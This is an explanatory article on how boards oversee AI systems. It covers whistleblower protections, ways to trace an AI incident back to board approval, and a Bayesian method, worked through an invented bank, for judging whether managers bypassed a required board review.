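The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Its Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person's efforts to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule does not protect conversations with journalists. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that the whistleblower program's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules internally.

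OpenAI's former exit terms show why limits on gag clauses matter. Until May 2024, the company threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

California's SB 53 is narrower and covers only employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Larger developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, which gives staff a route to the board that does not depend on the chief executive. A report that accuses an officer or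 director does not have to go to that person.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, including shareholders and non-executive directors, but it applies to reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields such as financial services, product safety and data protection. The EU AI Act adds breaches of its own rules to that list.

| Law | Who it protects | Does it cover a bypass that broke only the company's own rules? |
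|---|---|---|
| SEC program | People who report possible securities violations to the SEC | Only if the bypass also points to a securities violation, such as a false statement to investors |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, including those who report internally | Only if the employee reasonably suspects fraud or a breach of SEC rules |
| SB 53 | Safety-risk staff at frontier developers | Yes, if it creates a catastrophic danger; skipping a review promised in the published framework may itself break SB 53 |
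| EU directive | Workers, shareholders, directors and others | Generally not, though some countries' laws go further |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | People who work on AI | Only if the company failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

None of these laws protects someone simply for reporting that management bypassed the board. Suppose the bank's engineer tells the risk committee's chair that the lending model skipped its required review, but the model is accurate and lawful. She has probably reported only a breach of the bank's own rules. If the bank had told investors that the committee approves every model, the same report could concern a false statement, and she would have a much stronger claim to protection. She should check the bank's public statements, preferably with a lawyer, before she reports.

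The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would partly fill this gap. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law involving AI, certain security weaknesses, or a company's failure to respond to a serious danger from AI, even if no law forbids the danger. The bill appears to be still pending, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

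Listed American companies must already give employees a confidential channel for sending accounting complaints to the audit committee. A board could, without waiting for Congress, open that channel to reports of AI decisions that skipped a required approval, and promise not to punish anyone who uses it in good faith. Such a promise is weaker than a statute, but it would cover reports that existing statutes leave out.

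### From an incident back to the approval

The health insurer's board kept claims from patients with rare illnesses out of the claims model. Suppose that in October the model denies treatment to one of these patients, who ends up in the hospital. An investigator can work back from the denial in five steps:

1. Preserve the system's logs, and establish which version of the model made the decision and whether an employee reviewed it.
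2. Find out why the claim reached the model at all.
3. If someone changed the settings, identify who did it, when, and on whose authority.
4. Compare the change with what the board had approved, using the minutes and the papers filed with them.
5. Check what the directors heard afterwards, and whether they could still have stopped the change.

The second step is often decisive, because the same harm to the patient could have happened in three ways. If a clerk entered the wrong illness code, the safeguard failed but nobody bypassed the board. If the head of claims removed the exclusion in August to clear a backlog, he overrode the board's condition, and the question is whether anyone had authorized him to do so. If the committee approved the change in July, responsibility moves to the directors.

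An investigator should also look for earlier incidents. If the model had wrongly decided 40 such claims since August, somebody probably noticed before October, and their messages may show how far up the company the warning went.

An investigation can uncover both why an AI system failed and what employees knew about the incident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the car had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its response, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next morning. Staff played a video of the crash at the meetings,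 but connection problems interrupted it and nobody pointed out the dragging.

Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The investigation reconstructed almost hour by hour who knew about the dragging, but it focused mainly on what Cruise told regulators and was not designed to establish whether directors had properly approved the driverless service. When a company commissions a report after an incident, an investigator should read the instructions for the report before treating the absence of criticism of the board as a finding.

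### What federal prosecutors may add

On November 5, 2026, the US Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil AI cases (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* says it will deal with foreign states, international criminal groups, and fraud by individuals or companies. At the task force's request, federal prosecutors will notify it when they open AI investigations and before they seek charges or settle.

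Bypassing a board is not in itself a federal crime, so the task force will seldom investigate it directly. But prosecutors looking into a fraud can use subpoenas and search warrants to get emails, test results and chatbot logs that a shareholder can't. Grand jury material usually stays secret. If a company settles, though, it often has to agree to a public statement of facts, which may show who knew about the system and when.

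The Department of Justice (2026) followed on December 3 with guidance on how prosecutors will assess compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do, how they track its risks, and how management learns about incidents and responds. Prosecutors will also consider whether a company's leaders appear to understand the risks. Under the department's older general guidance, they already ask what information the board examined in the area where the misconduct occurred.

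The guidance creates no new legal duties and does not require companies to keep particular records, but it gives them an incentive to do so, because a company that wants lenient treatment has to show that its controls worked. An insurer with a dated record of what its board allowed the claims model to do can show that the head of claims exceeded those limits. Without that record, this is harder to show. Smalley quotes the memo's warning that instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves establish that a program is effective.

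Prosecutors will also look for willful blindness, a deliberate effort not to learn the truth, which could matter for boards that prefer vague reports. In Delaware, directors who never learned what a regulator's letters were about had a better defense, but in a criminal case, evidence that executives had deliberately kept the details out of their reports could count against them.

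## Judging whether the board was bypassed

An investigator usually has to decide how much she can prove from a launch date, a rule, a few documents that don't mention the decision, and perhaps one insider's account. She seldom gets a confession or a complete file. Working in a fixed order helps her avoid the easy mistake of becoming suspicious first and then looking for a rule to match.

Anyone who suspects that the board was bypassed should begin by writing the suspicion as a claim that could turn out to be false. At Ashford Bank, an invented lender, the minutes don't mention the lending model but are otherwise complete. The claim there is that management launched the model in January without the risk committee approval that the bank's rules required.

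Next she confirms that the rule was in force on that date. If no rule applied and management did not mislead the directors, the finding is an oversight gap, and she can stop looking for a missing vote. If a rule did apply, she lists the evidence on both sides, including records she expected to find but can't. Then she looks for an innocent explanation that fits all of it.

### Testing the innocent explanations

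Of the bank's answers, the easiest to check is that the committee had delegated the decision. If it had, a policy or resolution dated before January should give an officer that authority, and the launch should have met its conditions. If the policy required a quarterly summary to the committee, she should check whether the next one lists the model, since an officer who was hiding it would be unlikely to include it.

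The bank might say instead that someone briefed the directors informally. That could satisfy a duty to report to the committee, but not a duty to get its approval. Directors sometimes know things that the minutes omit. Strine cites several cases in which Delaware courts, under the older inspection law, let shareholders see emails and texts because so much business took place in them. But a real briefing usually leaves some trace, such as a calendar entry or a follow-up question. If a director remembers a discussion that the minutes leave out, Strine suggests asking why, if it mattered, the director voted to approve those minutes. There may be a good answer, but gaps in the minutes helped the Disney suit go forward in 2003, and the directors won only after four years of gathering evidence and a long trial.

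A third possibility is that the committee discussed the model with its lawyers and the company blacked out that part of the minutes. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart’s Officers and Directors* (2023) describes minutes so heavily redacted that they showed only that a topic had come up. The court inferred that the discussions supported the shareholders' claims. Courts give shareholders the benefit of the doubt early in a lawsuit, so an investigator shouldn't treat that inference as an estimate of what happened. She should ask for the date, the attendance and the result of any vote, which a company can normally give without revealing legal advice.

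A board vote in March to keep the model would not refute a claim that the board was bypassed in January. The investigator should also check whether the board gave its approval as early as the records suggest. Strine cites a case involving Netsmart, a technology company, whose special committee approved the minutes of ten meetings in one sitting after a lawsuit had begun. A written consent must be unanimous, so the approval dates from the last signature.

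Finally, the bank might argue that directors approved the model when they approved the budget. This is sometimes true, depending on what the budget said and how the board normally works. In the Odfjell dispute over a terminal company's refinancing, the Delaware Court of Chancery described how the same board had handled an earlier loan. In November 2019, the board approved the budget and told management to seek a credit facility. It approved the final terms separately in March 2020, two days before the finance chief signed. The new refinancing also needed a final vote, even though the chief executive's bonus depended on completing it. At Ashford, a budget line reading "lending technology, $2 million" would show that directors approved some spending, but not that they approved letting a model decide loans.

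### How far a sign should move the estimate

The investigator can use likelihood ratios to weigh the explanations that are still possible after this. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a sign is if management bypassed the board than if it did not. A sign with a ratio of 10 is strong evidence of a bypass, while a sign with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally common in both cases.

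The figures for Ashford are invented, and "bypass" here means launching without the required approval. Suppose the investigator starts with a 20% chance of a bypass. She finds that the bank's filings don't mention any board review of the model. She thinks this is 90% likely if there was a bypass and 60% likely if there wasn't, a ratio of 1.5. She then finds that the minutes don't mention a review either, which she thinks is 95% likely if there was a bypass and 15% likely if there wasn't, a ratio of about 6.3.

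It is easiest to follow the arithmetic by imagining 1,000 companies in Ashford's position:

| | Bypass | No bypass | Chance of a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Filings are silent | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Minutes are silent too | 171 | 72 | 70% |

The same calculation works with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a 27% chance, and multiplying by 6.33 gives 2.375, which is 70%. (To turn odds into a chance, divide them by themselves plus one.)

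Silence in a company's filings changes the estimate so little because careful companies are often silent too. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings that the companies involved made before and after them. For half of the incidents, the company didn't disclose that type of risk either before or after. Disclosures covered 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found passages about actual harm in only seven of 9,821 annual reports, and attributes this to where companies report incidents rather than to how rarely incidents occur. Both studies suggest that silence in filings is normal, but neither measured disclosure of board approvals, so they can't provide the 60% figure.

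Minutes that don't mention a model's approval are stronger evidence that the committee never approved it because a committee would normally record that decision. American courts reason similarly. In *United States v. Robinson* (1976), a bank robbery case in the Second Circuit, prosecutors challenged a witness by showing that there was no record of a check he had supposedly received. The court accepted that if an event would ordinarily leave a record, the lack of one supports an inference that it did not happen.

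The investigator can also test her 15% estimate of how often a proper approval goes unrecorded. Suppose she knows from other sources that the committee approved 20 other models. If the minutes record 19 of those approvals, the rate is about 5%, and the chance of a bypass rises to 88%. If they record only ten, the rate is about 50%, and the chance of a bypass falls to 42%.

She should be more careful about drawing conclusions from missing records if the bank could lawfully withhold them. *Citing Thin Board Record* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) quotes a Delaware judge's reasoning that a company would probably have produced any documents that cleared it. That reasoning makes sense for minutes and written consents, but it is weaker for emails, because companies now have good legal grounds to refuse to produce even harmless ones.

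### When the ratios can't be multiplied

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the minutes and the filings omit board approval for separate reasons. But lawyers may draft the filings from the minutes, so if a secretary forgets to record an approval, the filings may omit it too.

Among the 800 companies without a bypass, 15%, or 120, have silent minutes. If the filings are based on the minutes, all 120 also have silent filings, instead of the 72 in the table. Among the 200 companies with a bypass, 180 have silent filings, and in this case all 180 also have silent minutes. Both records are therefore silent at 300 companies, and 180 of those had a bypass, so the chance of a bypass is 60%. For Ashford, the chance is between 60% and 70%, depending on how closely the lawyers relied on the minutes. Insiders' accounts can overlap in the same way if three employees all heard the story from one engineer.

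The result depends even more on the starting figure:

| Starting chance | After both silences, if they are separate | If the filings came from the minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 24% |
| 20% | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 86% |

Nobody has counted how often managements bypass their boards, so the starting figure is a guess. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give step-by-step guidance for applying this kind of reasoning to case studies, but warn that researchers can't specify the probabilities unambiguously, which is a good reason to distrust a result like 70.4%. The method is still useful for finding which assumption the verdict depends on. An investigator should try a low starting figure and a high one, and if her verdict changes, she needs more evidence. She should also avoid counting evidence twice, for example by raising her starting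 figure because an engineer complained and then adding the complaint again later.

### Which evidence separates a bypass from a proper review

Researchers who reconstruct events from case evidence classify each piece by what it can show. BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, describes "straw-in-the-wind" signs, which fit several explanations, "hoop" tests, which a claim must pass, and "smoking guns", which are enough to support a claim. The claim that management skipped a required approval passes a hoop test only if a rule required that approval. Filings that don't mention an approval are a straw-in-the-wind sign, because the board may have given one that the company didn't disclose.

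The ranking below runs from the most useful evidence to the least:

| Evidence | How well it separates a bypass from a proper review | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A manager's own words about avoiding or misleading the board | Very well | People seeking a proper approval almost never write this |
| Launch logs and contracts, set beside a complete set of approvals | Very well for a missing or late approval | Routine records carry dates, and few people have a reason to alter them |
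| The board's paper, set beside management's own test results | Very well for a misleading report | A large omission is hard to explain as summarizing |
| An insider's firsthand account | Fairly well, and better with a document | Memories fade, and some insiders hold grudges |
| Silence in full minutes that the board approved promptly | Fairly well | A proper approval would normally appear |
| Conflicting public statements | Modestly | Executives exaggerate and lawyers draft loosely |
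| Silent filings, redactions or a refusal to answer | Poorly | Careful companies do the same |
| An accident or a bad result | Hardly at all | Systems that directors approved properly also fail |

A manager's own words are the first evidence to look for, because they can show that the board was bypassed more firmly than silence in the minutes can. One example comes from Market Basket, a privately owned supermarket chain in New England. Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, recounts how its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas, told directors in 2012 that "there's only one boss in the company". He also described his management style as not coming back to the board to "ask for permission". The board dismissed him in 2014, partly for failing to provide information, and he later admitted that he hadn't given directors what they were asking for.

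The same case shows that the record of a meeting can make directors look content when they are not. Demoulas soon returned as chief executive, and new directors spent years trying to get more cooperation from him. But in April 2024 the board unanimously gave him a bonus and a raise, and nobody mentioned any concerns about governance. Laster accepted that withholding the money would have been highly provocative, and that the directors' approval "did not mean that everything was hunky-dory".

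### Whether a committee or an expert should lower suspicion

Ashford might point out that its board has a technology committee or a director with AI experience. If such boards were known to oversee AI better, the investigator could start with a lower estimate of the chance that the board was bypassed. Hardly any research tests this for AI, and most of the closest studies measure something else.

The largest reported difference is in profits. Weill, Woerner and colleagues (2025) found that companies whose boards had at least three directors with digital and AI skills earned a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while other companies were 3.8 points below theirs. MIT CISR, the research center behind the study, says the study used machine learning to analyze directors' biographies at 2,788 large US companies. But profitable companies may find it easier to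 recruit such directors, and the result concerns profits rather than controls or incidents.

*Make your board a springboard for AI benefits*, a survey of 950 business leaders by the consultancy Grant Thornton, found that the 11% who reported strong board oversight of AI were more confident in their companies' controls. The same people described both the oversight and the controls, so an optimistic respondent would rate both highly. A board can also have an AI expert without using the expertise. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance From Director Expertise to Board Effectiveness* found that the share of boards reporting an AI expert rose from 15% to 25%, but only 14% had effectively integrated the expertise by mid-2025.

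Cybersecurity is the closest subject with data on actual incidents. Frank's *Board technology expertise and data breaches* covers 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. Most of the arrangements she studied, including specialist committees and directors, were associated with more breaches, probably because companies add them after an attack. When she controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* similarly reports that breached companies are more likely to write technology oversight into their audit committee's charter. A new AI clause in a charter may therefore be a response to a failure the public hasn't heard about.

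The evidence for expertise is somewhat better. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a study of US public companies from 2010 to 2021, found that companies where a larger share of directors held technology degrees had fewer breaches, especially ones that exploited human error. Their breaches also exposed fewer records and cost less. To check that the directors were not just a sign of a better-run company, the study used differences in how many such directors were available in each state. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026), a study of Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018, found that the chief executive's technology experience and the board's ties to technology firms reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger companies, compared with smaller ones.

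*Inexpert Supervision*, based on interviews with 20 directors and 18 cybersecurity executives and consultants, suggests why expertise might matter. Directors without it held the same meetings and received the same kinds of reports as expert directors, but their oversight was mostly symbolic. They tended to ask questions like "How are we doing?" and were worse at noticing when the security chief had filtered a report. The sample is small, and experts have an interest in saying that boards need experts. Still, directors without expertise would be the easiest to mislead with a report about an AI model.

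None of these studies counted how often boards were bypassed. An investigator could reasonably lower her starting estimate of the likelihood of a bypass slightly if several committee members could have understood the model's test results. The existence of a committee alone doesn't justify lowering it.

### Four verdicts and two kinds of error

The evidence can support four verdicts:

| Verdict | What it requires | What the investigator can fairly do |
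|---|---|---|
| No sign | She found a proper approval, or nothing that points to a bypass | State what she searched, without declaring management cleared |
| Grounds to ask | Silence or contradictions in public documents | Put specific, dated questions to the company |
| Grounds to investigate | A rule applied and there is at least one fairly strong sign, but an innocent explanation is still open | Seek internal records and firsthand accounts |
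| Established | Records or admissions prove the rule, the date and the missing approval or misleading report, and the innocent explanations have failed | Say that management bypassed the board |

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance (2026)*, a study of 480 AI incidents, similarly distinguishes documented compliance, an absence of evidence, and violations that a court or regulator has confirmed. An investigator who merges the last two categories would treat every badly documented decision as a violation.

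Ashford's 60% to 70% is grounds to investigate. It doesn't yet prove a bypass, even though the usual civil standard of proof is anything above 50%, because the figure comes from guesses and the bank hasn't had a chance to produce a delegation or a signed consent. If the bank looks for both and finds neither, and its executives confirm that nobody asked the committee, the bypass is established.

If the investigator skipped that step and accused management wherever the filings and minutes were both silent, she would make 243 accusations among the imaginary 1,000 companies, and 72 of them would be wrong. If the filings were based on the minutes, she would make 300 accusations, and 120 would be wrong. Some of the people she accused would have acted under a valid delegation. False accusations damage their reputations and give boards a reason to vote on everything. She can avoid many of these mistakes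 by asking for the delegation before she publishes.

She would also miss 29 of the 200 bypasses, because one of the documents mentioned a review. These figures leave out misleading reports. Minutes that record a vote are strong evidence that the vote took place, but they would read the same whether management's paper was honest or false. The likelihood ratio for deception is therefore close to 1, and tidy minutes should hardly change her estimate of the probability that management deceived the board.

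Good paperwork can also hide a decision that management has already made. Strine cites a case about the drug company Valeant in which the minutes suggested that directors had rubber-stamped a "predetermined outcome". To detect this, the investigator needs records from outside the boardroom. Suppose another bank's minutes show a careful discussion of its lending model on December 15 and a unanimous vote to approve it. But the bank's five-year, non-cancelable contract with the vendor is dated October 3, and the bank told 250 loan officers in November that they would lose their jobs. By the time the committee voted, management had left it almost nothing to decide.
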